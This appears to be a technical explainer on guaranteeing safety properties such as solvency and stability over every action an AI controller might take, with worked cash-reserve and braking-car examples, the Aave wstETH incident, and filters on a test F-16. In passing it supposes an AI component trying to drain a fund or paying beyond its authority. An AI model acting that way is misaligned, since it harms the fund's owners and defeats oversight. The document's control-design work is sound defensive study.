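# Enforcing Safety Invariants over Every Action an AI Controller Can Take

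## Control systems with an AI component and the rules they must obey

A control system repeatedly measures a process and acts on it to keep it behaving as its operators intend. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, and the software that sets interest rates in an automated lending market. For most of the field's history, an engineer designed the part that chooses the actions and could write it down as a formula. In some systems, a trained model, often a neural network, now chooses the actions, and its designers usually cannot tell from its internals how it will act in a new situation. One way to address this is to build the rest of the system so that a few chosen properties hold whatever the model proposes, such as that a fund never runs out of money or that an aircraft never drops below its minimum altitude. The methods for doing so come from control theory, the mathematics of systems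 under feedback, and from formal verification, the practice of proving that a design meets its specification.

### The update rule

Control theorists describe such a system in one line:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the *state*, the numbers that describe the system now and, together with future actions and disturbances, determine its future. The *action* u is what the controller chooses. The *disturbance* w is any influence on the state that the controller does not choose, and x' is the state one step later. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, and a trained neural network can be one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update rule with a step counter. In that paper, either w lies within stated bounds and a proof must cover every value inside them, or w follows a stated probability distribution and the proof gives statements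 about probabilities and averages.

A drone's state must include more than its position, because a hovering drone and a falling one can be at the same point and have very different futures. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) use 14 numbers for a quadcopter's state: its errors in position, velocity, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration along each of three axes, plus its heading and how fast the heading turns.

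An easier example is a cash reserve that starts at 100 and must never fall below 20. Each day an AI component pays out an amount u between 0 and 10, revenue w between 2 and 6 comes in, and an accountant then counts what is left. The state is the balance x, a single number, and the update rule is x' = x − u + w. Nothing is known about how the AI component picks u, so it may be following a sensible spending plan or a forged invoice.

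### Where AI components choose the action

In flight, the AI's action is either a command to the aircraft or a setting for the controller that issues the commands. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 fighter in tests, with a human pilot aboard to monitor it and a switch for changing between human and AI control. D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents flying another modified F-16 had autonomously intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. Tsai and colleagues' AI component adjusts a controller instead of commanding the motors directly. Every tenth of a second, it picks the gains, the numbers that set how strongly an ordinary feedback controller corrects each error.

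In markets, the controller's action is often to set a parameter. Aave is a lending service run by programs, called smart contracts, on public blockchains. Its users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens against them. How much the market accepts and what it charges depend on parameters that have to be adjusted over time. *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025), by Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, describes an interface for automating these adjustments. A program outside the blockchain recommends a value, and smart contracts write it into the market only if enough time has passed and the value lies within an allowed range. The recommending program could be a learned one. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) describes an agent that changes Aave's supply and borrowing rates and is trained by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward includes a penalty for sudden changes, which discourages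 large jumps but does not prevent them, so one could still happen on any given day.

Payments are the newest case. Ramp, Mercury and other financial technology firms now give AI agents corporate cards to pay vendors and book travel, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Visa and Mastercard are developing a version for consumers, though Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, found many shoppers reluctant to let an agent make the final decision.

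### Admissible actions and safe actions

An *admissible action* is any action the system's interface will accept from the AI component in the current state. For the reserve, that means any payout from 0 to 10. Suppose the AI component pays 10 every day, which is always admissible, and revenue stays at 2. The reserve then falls by 8 a day, to 92 after the first day, 20 after the tenth and 12 after the eleventh.

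Limits on single steps in real systems leave the same gap. *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents*, the proposal that moved Aave's automated updates to the new interface, lets the caps on supply and borrowing change by at most 30% every three days on several networks. Ten 30% increases within a month would multiply a cap by almost 14 (1.3^10). Whether a market can bear that depends on its collateral and liquidity, which a percentage limit does not take into account.

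An *invariant* is a property that, once true of the state, stays true at every later step. The invariant set for the reserve is every amount of 20 or more. A *safe action* is an admissible action that keeps the state in the invariant set whatever disturbance occurs. The worst revenue is 2, so a payout u is safe exactly when x − u + 2 is at least 20, which means u can be at most x − 18.

| Reserve today | Largest admissible payout | Worst reserve tomorrow after it | Largest safe payout | Worst reserve tomorrow after it |
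|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 92 | 10 | 92 |
| 28 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20 |

The rule changes nothing while the reserve holds 28 or more. Below that it tightens, but at the floor of 20 it still allows a payout of 2, which even the worst day's revenue replaces. The reserve starts above 20. If today's reserve x is at least 20 and the payout is at most x − 18, then tomorrow's reserve is at least x − (x − 18) + 2 = 20. The same step applies to every later day, so the reserve never falls below 20. This proof doesn't depend on the AI component's aims or training, so it covers a component that pays out at random as well as one that is trying to empty the fund.

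It does include revenue. A payout of 2 from a reserve of 20, followed by a single day's revenue of 1, leaves 19. The timing of the count also matters, because the limit would be x − 20 if the floor had to hold in the hours between the payout and the revenue.

For the reserve, paying nothing is always possible and always safe. Other systems have states that break no rule now but make a later violation unavoidable. A drone can be above its minimum altitude but falling so fast that full thrust will not stop it in time. Schoellig and colleagues give this as the reason that meeting a constraint now is a weaker condition than safety, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to actuator limits. The invariant set must therefore exclude such states, so that every state in it offers at least one admissible action that keeps the system inside (control invariance).

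### Properties of the whole system

A guarantee of this sort is *system-level*, meaning it concerns the whole state after every part has acted. Every component's output can pass its own check while the guaranteed property still fails. Aave had a costly failure of this kind on 10 March 2026.

Aave accepts the token wstETH as collateral. It slowly gains value against a related token, stETH, as it earns a yield. Someone who could fake a jump in that exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist, so Aave caps the rate it will use. The cap is a reference rate plus an allowance for growth since a reference date. According to Chaos Labs's *Post-Mortem* (2026), the company's algorithm tried to set the reference date to seven days earlier and the reference rate to that day's value, about 1.2282. The stored rate was about 1.1572, and the smart contract limited increases to 3% in three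 days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed in full. The cap therefore added only a week's growth to a rate that was too low. It came to about 1.1939, some 2.85% below the true exchange rate, and Aave valued the collateral at the cap. Borrowers who had been within their limits now appeared to be over them, which led to forced sales of about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, across 34 accounts.

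The contract accepted each new value, but together the values broke the requirement that the cap not fall below the live exchange rate. A check on the reference rate alone, or on the date alone, cannot express that requirement. Aave took on no bad debt, so a proof of its solvency would have held throughout the incident but would not have protected the 34 borrowers.

The two firms that examined the failure disagreed about its cause. Chaos Labs blamed the mismatch between the limits in the contracts and defended the design of its algorithm. LlamaRisk, a risk adviser partly funded by Aave's governing organisation, blamed the algorithm in its *Post-Mortem*, because the 3% limit was fixed and known in advance. LlamaRisk has the stronger case on the narrow point, since comparing the new cap with the live rate before sending the update would have caught the error. But an interface that accepts a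 harmful pair of values will accept it from the next algorithm too. LlamaRisk in effect conceded this when it recommended that a reviewer work out the effect of the most extreme update the limits allow before anyone delegates a parameter to an automated agent. That amounts to asking whether every admissible action is safe. Neither account describes the algorithm as a learned model, but the question would be the same if it were one. Chaos Labs's automated updates stopped a month later, and LlamaRisk took over the work by hand.

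In payments, a component's limit can fail to capture the property that matters in a different way. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller instead, the payment is within the card's limit but outside the agent's authority. A state that records only the money spent cannot distinguish the two purchases. The state must include the approval before any rule can refer to it, and specifications for agent payments have begun to include it. For instance, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) links a mandate covering what the agent is buying to a second one covering the payment.

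### Solvency, stability and bounded drift

Most properties that designers want to guarantee belong to a few families. *Solvency* means the system's resources never fall below its obligations, or below a stated floor. *Stability* means a state that starts close enough to a chosen operating point stays close to it and, in stronger versions, returns to it. *Bounded drift* means the change, or expected change, in a monitored quantity in one step never exceeds a stated limit.

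These properties do not imply one another. The unrestricted reserve never loses more than 8 in a day, so it satisfies a drift limit of 8 but still fails on day 11. A stable policy might return the reserve to 60 after every shock but let it dip to 15 on the way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes stability from safety, and says that a claim of stability should specify the region of states and the assumptions under which it holds.

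### Two ways to enforce a rule

A designer can enforce the rule "pay at most x − 18" in two places. One is the interface, which then rejects any larger payout, so every admissible action is safe. The other is a *safety filter* between the AI component and the fund. In that case the interface still accepts any payout from 0 to 10, and the filter passes safe proposals and replaces unsafe ones. If the reserve holds 25 and the AI component proposes 10, the filter reduces the payout to 7.

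Restricting the action set in advance leaves nothing to correct while the system runs, but a crude restriction also rules out safe actions. A flat limit of 2 a day would protect the reserve as well as the limit of x − 18 does, but the fund could never spend the 80 above the floor. The fund can pay nothing on a day when a payment is refused, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so each action on its restricted menu must be a complete way of flying. Tsai and colleagues built such a menu for a drone, with 81 sets of gains and a single mathematical certificate showing that the drone's errors stay within fixed bounds however the AI component switches among them. They then ran 700 simulated flights from states inside the certified region, and the drone never left it. Some flights started near the region's edge, and some used randomly chosen gains. The certificate assumes an exact model of the drone.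 When the researchers delayed the sensor readings by 100 milliseconds, none of the controllers they tested kept the drone safe.

Correcting an AI component's proposals lets it use its full range of actions wherever that is harmless. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a filter of this type on the X-62 VISTA, the aircraft in D'Urso's report. The filter leaves the pilot's commands unchanged until the aircraft nears a limit, then blends them with a backup manoeuvre prepared in advance, such as a return to level flight. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted airspace. The filter can also be used with AI pilots, but in these flights it was used with a human, who deliberately tried to break the limits in some of the tests. A pilot doing this is a reasonable stand-in for an AI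 component whose behaviour nobody is willing to make assumptions about, although one person's attempts over five flights cover only a small part of what such a component might propose.

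## A guarantee over every action, compared with testing and with verifying one controller

The X-62's test flights support a claim about the flights that took place, while the quadcopter's certificate covers every order of switching among the gains. A proof about one policy falls between the two in scope. It covers every state that policy might meet but does not extend to any other policy.

The claims differ in which cases they cover. In the table, S is the set of states the system should stay in, π is a policy and f is the update rule.

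| Claim | What must hold | For which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | The state stayed in S | The trajectories that someone ran |
| Fixed-policy | f(x, π(x), w) is in S | Every state x in S and every disturbance w within its bounds, for one policy π |
| All-actions | f(x, u, w) is in S | Every state x in S, every admissible action u and every disturbance w within its bounds |

Both proofs examine a single step and extend to a run of any length as the reserve's proof does. An all-actions guarantee implies a fixed-policy guarantee for every policy whose outputs the interface accepts. It also covers a component whose choices depend on more than the state, such as an agent that decides on a payment after reading an email.

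### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose each test run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, that probability is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so 10,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above roughly 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The limit is generally close to 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. If each run covers one cash reserve for one day, an operator with 1,000 reserves could still see a failure every three or four days on average, even after 10,000 clean runs.

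The limit also applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the tests. This is a serious restriction for a controller, because its own actions help determine which states it meets later. For example, a policy for the cash reserve might pay out 4 a day while the balance is 30 or more, and 10 a day below that. Training that never visited low balances could easily leave such a flaw. In simulated 30-day runs from a balance of 100, the reserve loses at most 2 a day and ends no lower than 40, so even a million runs would produce no failure. In operation, the fund keeps running after 30 days. If daily revenue varies independently around an average of 4, the balance has no trend and is certain to fall below 30 eventually. It then drops by at least 4 a day and is under its floor of 20 within three days.

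Retraining changes the distribution again. The new policy acts a little differently and so reaches slightly different states, which prompt different actions. Runs of the old version don't sample the new one's behavior, so an operator who retrains every week needs another 10,000 runs every week to keep the same limit. Rerunning the old scenarios is not enough if the developer has been fixing failures until those scenarios pass, because the scenarios have then become training data and the results are no longer an independent sample.

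### Proving that one neural controller is stable

A proof about a fixed policy does not depend on how the tests were sampled. A stability proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. It takes a box of states around the operating point and defines S as the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. For every state in S, the next state must lie in the box, and V must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ. The next state is then also in S, so the system never leaves S, and V keeps shrinking as the state converges to the operating point. S is therefore part of the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system converges.

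A neural network with one neuron is enough to show this for the cash reserve. Suppose it pays out one eighth of the amount by which the balance exceeds 40, and nothing when the balance is 40 or less. If revenue is exactly 4 every day, the balance settles at 72, where the payout is also 4. The distance from 72 is a Lyapunov function for balances between 20 and 120. This distance shrinks by an eighth each day when the balance is above 40, and by at least a thirteenth when the balance is from 20 to 40.

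Larger networks need a computer search, and developers usually train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) notes that this often fails from a random start, and trains in stages instead. The controller network first learns to imitate a standard linear controller. A second network then learns a Lyapunov function for that controller, and finally the two train together. The second network is built so that its output is always zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere, so it only remains to prove that V decreases.

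During training, a program searches for counterexamples, which are states where V fails to fall. It starts from many random states, follows the gradient towards counterexamples, and adds any it finds to the training data. The search takes little compute and is much harder to pass than random testing. In 2025, Li, Zhong and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Without the training stage that uses counterexamples, every controller still passed a test on sampled trajectories but failed the search. The controllers may have worked well, since a state where V does not fall is not the same as a crash, but their Lyapunov functions could not be used in a proof.

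A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because it checks only some of the infinitely many states. The verifier therefore works on whole boxes of states. It replaces each curved or kinked operation in the network with one straight line above it and another below. Combining these lines gives a linear bound on the whole expression, and this bound is lowest at a corner of the box. If that lowest value has the right sign, every state in the box satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where the straight lines fit more closely.

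The same method can prove that the one-neuron policy never breaks the reserve's floor, now with revenue anywhere between 2 and 6. A payout u is safe when the margin x − 18 − u is not negative. For balances from 20 to 120, a crude check takes the smallest value of x − 18, which is 2, and the largest payout, which is 10, and concludes only that the margin is at least −8. That is inconclusive, because it pairs the lowest balance with the payout made at the highest. Splitting the range helps:

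| Balances | Smallest x − 18 | Largest payout | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 120 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 20 to 70 | 2 | 3.75 | −1.75 |
| 70 to 120 | 52 | 10 | 42 |
| 20 to 45 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| 45 to 70 | 27 | 3.75 | 23.25 |

The last three rows cover the whole range and all have positive margins, which completes the proof. A straight-line bound proves the same result without splitting the range. Between 20 and 120 the payout never exceeds (x − 20)/10, so the margin is at least 0.9x − 16, which is never below 2. The balance also cannot rise above 120, since from 120 it can reach at most 116.

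A verifier can also run out of time before it proves the condition or finds a counterexample. That result is inconclusive, and the controller may still be safe.

### How large a system the proofs can handle

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues proved stability for a neural controller together with a neural observer, a network that estimates the state from incomplete sensor readings. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the controller sees the whole state, and had handled up to about four state variables. Yang and colleagues' verifier took 1.1 hours on a six-variable model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. When the quadrotor had to work from six lidar beams, the proof covered eight variables, including the errors in the estimated state, and took 8.9 hours. Part of the gain came from requiring V to fall only inside S. When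 they required it to fall across the whole box, as earlier methods did, their search always found counterexamples for the quadrotor. In MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024), Sicun Gao, a computer scientist not involved in the work, still called scalability "the key bottleneck".

In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues modelled motion in continuous time, which makes the condition harder to check. Their verifier completed the proof for systems with two and four variables, taking about 21 hours for the four-variable system. For a quadrotor with six variables, it took about 58 hours to prove that the quadrotor could not leave a certain set, and it did not prove convergence. They had no proof for a full quadrotor with 12 variables. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often still found states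 where V did not decrease.

By July 2026, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, had a proof for a robot arm with eight variables under any disturbance within stated bounds. Because the disturbance never stops, the proof shows only that the arm ends up near its operating point. The longest part of the proof took about nine and a half hours on one graphics processor. They also showed that, in the worst case, the computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes with two variables, 256 with eight, and 16,384 with the 14 variables that describe the quadcopter with the switching gains.

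This limit remains even when the claim is weaker. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, checked only whether a fixed controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states over at most 50 steps. The specification holds in eight of their 12 benchmark problems. Their tool proved this for six of the eight, and the largest problem it proved had six variables. None of the six tools they compared could determine whether the specification held for a quadrotor with 12 variables.

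Another option is to accept a probability of success instead of certainty. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) reports a controller for an eight-variable quadrotor with a certified bound of 0.978 on that probability over 20 steps. Its certificate uses polynomials instead of neural networks. Convergence can also be proved under random disturbances if V falls on average. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) uses such a function to prove that a system eventually settles in a chosen region with probability 1, even if disturbances sometimes push it out first.

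Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the verifier's bounds as a training signal. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, the resulting planar quadrotor controller took a fifth of the time to verify. The checking itself can also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's code had skipped some of the states it was supposed to check.

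### The case for covering every action

A proof about one fixed policy is useful only while that policy is in control. The argument for guaranteeing safety over every action assumes that the policy is opaque, that developers will update it, that it may face an adversary, and that the *plant* (the process under control) is easier to model than the policy.

A verifier can check a neural network without interpreting it, but it needs the weights, a small number of inputs and enough time. A designer who wants a proof can choose a network that is easier to verify. An agent built on a large language model is much harder to verify, because its input is text rather than a few numbers whose ranges can be divided and checked piece by piece, and an operator who rents the model from another company doesn't have the weights. The way a policy was trained doesn't supply the missing guarantee either. Schoellig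 and colleagues list the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and their entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant is "none intrinsic".

Updates are a stronger reason, but how strong depends on how frequent they are. A fixed-policy proof applies to one set of weights, so any change to them means running the verifier again. Verification took 33 seconds for Yang and colleagues' pendulum and nine and a half hours for the robot arm. Even the longer time would be tolerable if the developer updated the controller once a month, but not if the policy kept learning while it operated. The new proof may also fail, in which case the operator has to keep the old policy or run the new one without a guarantee.

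Test statistics are almost irrelevant against an adversary, who will look for the rare failure instead of sampling at random. Proofs about a fixed policy are more robust. The proof for the one-neuron policy allows for the worst possible revenue every day, so it holds whether bad luck or a saboteur causes the loss. A forged invoice cannot affect that policy, because it reads only the balance. The proof no longer applies if an attacker replaces the network, or if the policy reads documents that the proof left out. A guarantee over every action covers both cases, provided that the attacker cannot also change the interface or falsify the balance.

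The premise that engineers know the plant better than the policy is literally false when they have the policy's weights, because they then know the policy exactly and the plant only approximately. The premise becomes plausible if "the policy" means whatever will be running next year. Its plausibility also depends on the plant. The reserve's update rule is bookkeeping, and a drone's equations are well understood, but a lending market is harder to model because it includes borrowers and traders who react to each new parameter.

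Both kinds of proof need a model of the plant, so model errors can undermine either one. Some proofs use a learned model. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) fits a model to recorded data, then trains and verifies a controller on that model. An all-actions guarantee relies on the model more heavily than a proof about one controller does, because the model must be right for every admissible action, including extreme ones that no sensible policy would take and that the data may not contain. Testing is valuable here because it can use the real plant, or a simulator that includes effects the proof ignored, such as the sensor delay that made the quadcopter's controllers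 fail.

The case for a guarantee over every action is therefore strongest when the controller changes often, reads untrusted material or belongs to someone else, and the plant it acts on has simple, well-known rules. An agent that makes payments from a fund fits this description well. A fixed-policy proof may be better for a small network that steers a robot arm and rarely changes.

### What a guarantee over all actions forbids

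The main objection to covering every action is that it can rule out useful behaviour that a particular policy would carry out safely. For example, the flat limit of 2 a day on the reserve's payouts rules out the one-neuron policy, which is also safe but pays out 7.5 from a balance of 100. With revenue averaging 4 a day, that policy spends about 4 a day in the long run, twice what the flat limit allows.

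The limit of x − 18 does not have this drawback. The one-neuron policy never exceeds it, as the positive margins proved. More generally, if a policy provably keeps the system in S, each action it takes in S is safe by definition, so a filter that blocks only unsafe actions for the same S and disturbances will never interfere with it. The objection therefore applies to guarantees that forbid more than they need to.

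This can happen in several ways. The designer may use a smaller set than the policy needs, perhaps because the larger one was too hard to compute. For example, a filter that kept the reserve above 40 would block payouts that the floor of 20 allows. The policy may also have information that is missing from the state. If the balance is 20 and a customer's payment of 6 is certain to arrive today, paying out 6 is harmless, but the limit still allows only 2. Adding confirmed payments to the state would fix this, but there would then be a larger state to analyse. When the AI component chooses among controllers, a guarantee for every order of switching can exclude a controller that would be safe if the component kept using it.

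## Invariant sets and how they are computed

Every guarantee so far has assumed that the set S is known. For the reserve, S was the set of all states that obey the rule, but for most machines the designer has to work out which of those states can keep obeying it.

### The braking car

The state of a car driving straight at a wall is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and the safety constraint is d ≥ 0. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies the constraint, but it needs 40 m to stop, so no action can prevent a crash. The set of states with d ≥ 0 is therefore not invariant.

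At full braking the car stops in v²/10 metres. Suppose it starts with at least that much room, so d ≥ v²/10. If it brakes fully, d shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance, so the inequality holds until the car stops.

That depends on someone braking in time. Suppose an AI component may choose any acceleration from −5 to 3 m/s², and a supervisor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, a car at 20 m/s covers 2.015 m before the next check and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs another 41.209 m to stop. The AI component can have a free hand until the next check only if the wall is at least 43.2 m away. At shorter distances some of its choices are safe and others are not:

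| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Safe accelerations for the next 0.1 s (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 45 m | −5 to 3 |
| 42 m | −5 to 0 |
| 41 m | −5 to about −2.5 |
| 40 m | −5 only |
| 39 m | none |

### Some action or every action

A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, at least one admissible action keeps the system inside. It is *forward invariant under all actions* if, from every state in it, every admissible action does. The *robust* version of each property requires the same for every disturbance within the specified bounds.

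| Property of S | What must hold at every state x in S |
|---|---|
| Forward invariant under all actions | f(x, u) is in S for every admissible u |
| Control invariant | f(x, u) is in S for some admissible u |
| Robustly forward invariant under all actions | f(x, u, w) is in S for every admissible u and every w |
| Robustly control invariant | There is one admissible u for which f(x, u, w) is in S for every w |

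The set d ≥ v²/10 is control invariant. No set of states in front of the wall is forward invariant under all actions, because an AI component that keeps accelerating will hit the wall from any distance. But if the interface blocks every acceleration outside the safe ranges above, d ≥ v²/10 becomes forward invariant under all the remaining actions. Designers usually guarantee safety over every action this way, by finding a control invariant set and then removing the actions that lead out of it.

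In the robust case, the order of "some" and "every" matters because the controller must commit to an action before it sees the disturbance. Suppose the reserve's owner also sets a ceiling of 22, so the balance must stay between 20 and 22. From a balance of 20, the payout can be at most 2 in case revenue is 2, and must be at least 4 in case revenue is 6. No payout meets both limits, although a controller that saw the revenue first could pay out exactly that amount. The lowest ceiling that works is 24, which leaves exactly one safe payout in each state, x − 18.

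Wider disturbance bounds shrink the robust set. If the car's braking can vary between 4 and 5 m/s² with the road surface, the robust set requires a distance of v²/8, or 50 m at 20 m/s. If refunds could push the reserve's daily revenue down to −1, the balance could fall even when nothing is paid out, so no balance would be safe forever.

The union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, so there is always a largest one, as Rungger and Tabuada (2016) note in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*. The overlap of two such sets may not be invariant, because at a state in the overlap the controller may have to brake to stay in one set and accelerate to stay in the other. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, where they simulated a left turn across traffic. They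 computed one set for waiting until an oncoming car had passed and another for turning before the next one arrived. Their controller checks both sets, but they do not claim that the overlap is invariant, since a single acceleration that serves both purposes may not exist.

### Nagumo's condition

When time is continuous, the state cannot jump, so it can leave a set only through the boundary. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, the state's velocity points into the set or along its edge. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, give the formula for a set of states with g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a smooth function whose gradient ∇g is not zero on the boundary:

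∇g(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0

f(x) is the velocity of the state, not the next state, and the left side is the rate at which g changes. For the car, g is v²/10 − d. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate a, so g changes at the rate v(1 + a/5). If the car is moving, this rate is zero at a = −5, which is full braking, and positive for any weaker braking, so full braking is the only safe action at the boundary. The condition does not limit the action inside the set.

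Full braking keeps the car on the boundary, with no margin for error. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40.8 m to stop, so it hits the wall if it starts braking 40 m away. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a strict version of the theorem, in which the set stays invariant under small errors in the dynamics exactly when the velocity points strictly inward.

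The formula can also give the wrong answer where the gradient is zero. For example, the set x² ≤ 0 contains only the point 0. If x rises at a constant speed, the state leaves the set immediately, but the gradient 2x is zero at 0, so the formula gives 0 ≤ 0 and the set wrongly passes. Ghorbal and Sogokon warn that sets defined by several limits need similar care. The general form of the theorem avoids the gradient by using the *tangent cone*, the collection of directions that lead from a boundary point into the set or along its edge. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) turns this into a steering rule that projects the robot's intended velocity onto the cone.

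A system that moves in steps can jump across the boundary, so checking only the boundary is not enough. Instead, the condition in the table of definitions must hold at every state in S. For instance, at 41 m and 20 m/s the car is inside its set with a metre to spare, but accelerating at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds leaves it 2.2 m short of its stopping distance.

### Inductive invariants in program verification

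Computer scientists prove properties of programs in the same way, using an *inductive invariant*, which is a property that is true when the program starts and that every step preserves. The proof for the reserve's floor had this form. Ghorbal and Sogokon treat an inductive invariant as the counterpart of a forward invariant set.

A property can hold in every run of a program without being inductive. Suppose a program starts the car at rest 100 m from the wall and always brakes early enough. Then d ≥ 0 holds in every run, but we can't prove it step by step, because at each step we can assume only that d ≥ 0 holds now. That assumption allows a car 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a state the program never produces. We can instead prove the stronger property d ≥ v²/10, which every step preserves and which implies d ≥ 0. So a program verifier looking for a stronger property and a control engineer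 looking for a smaller set are solving the same problem.

The supervised car is a *hybrid system*, one that combines sudden changes with continuous motion. The AI component can switch to a new acceleration every tenth of a second, and the car moves smoothly in between. Under the definition in *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011), an inductive invariant must hold through both the switches and the motion.

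Ghorbal and Sogokon describe two procedures that automatically decide whether a set is forward invariant, but someone has to propose the set first. The procedures apply to sets written with polynomial inequalities and to polynomial equations of motion.

### Finding the largest set by working backwards

A method that Rungger and Tabuada trace to Dimitri Bertsekas computes the set from the constraint. Let X be the states that satisfy the constraint, and start with R₀ = X. Each round keeps only the states from which the controller can be sure of landing in the previous round's set:

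Rᵢ₊₁ = all x in X for which some admissible u puts f(x, u, w) in Rᵢ for every w

Rᵢ contains the states from which the controller can obey the constraint for i more steps. If two successive rounds give the same set, it is the largest control invariant set.

In a simple version of the car example, the car moves in one-second steps and its speed is always a multiple of 5 m/s. Braking from v to v − 5 takes one second and covers v − 2.5 metres. In each round, the distance required at speed v is therefore v − 2.5 metres plus the distance required at v − 5 in the previous round.

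| Speed | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 m | 7.5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 m | 12.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 0 m | 17.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m | 40 m |

A fifth round changes nothing, and the required room is v²/10 at every speed. Stopping the computation early would be dangerous. A car at 20 m/s with 30 m of room passes round 2, but after two seconds of full braking it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

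The method always finishes on a finite grid of states, and Sonmez and colleagues give a short proof. Each round can only remove states, so the removals must eventually stop. A round also can't remove any state in a control invariant set, because every state in such a set has an action that leads back into the set. So if the whole set remains after one round, it also remains after the next.

Replacing "some admissible u" with "every admissible u" gives the largest set that is forward invariant under all actions. The AI component's choice then counts as one more disturbance. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that the same shrinking sequence leads to the largest such set for a class of uncertain linear systems. For the reserve with payouts of up to 10 a day, the required balance starts at 20 and rises by 8 each round. Round 10 requires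 100, which matches the earlier finding that a reserve of 100 can last ten days and fail on the eleventh. No balance meets the requirement in every round, so the largest set is empty. The computation never stops, because no two rounds give the same set.

It can also run forever when the largest set is not empty. According to Rungger and Tabuada, this happens in one of the most popular settings, a linear system without disturbances whose limits on states and actions have flat sides. The sets it produces get closer and closer to the largest set, but in general they are not invariant, so a controller cannot rely on them. Rungger and Tabuada therefore add a small artificial disturbance in every round. The computation then stops after finitely many rounds, and the extra margin makes the resulting set invariant, though it is smaller and can be empty if the margin is too large. For systems without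 a control input, *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) gives relatively mild conditions under which the unmodified method finishes, including an operating point that attracts nearby states.

The largest invariant set also determines how much freedom the AI component can have. Rungger and Tabuada point out that any controller that enforces the constraints must choose actions that keep the system in this set.

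### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

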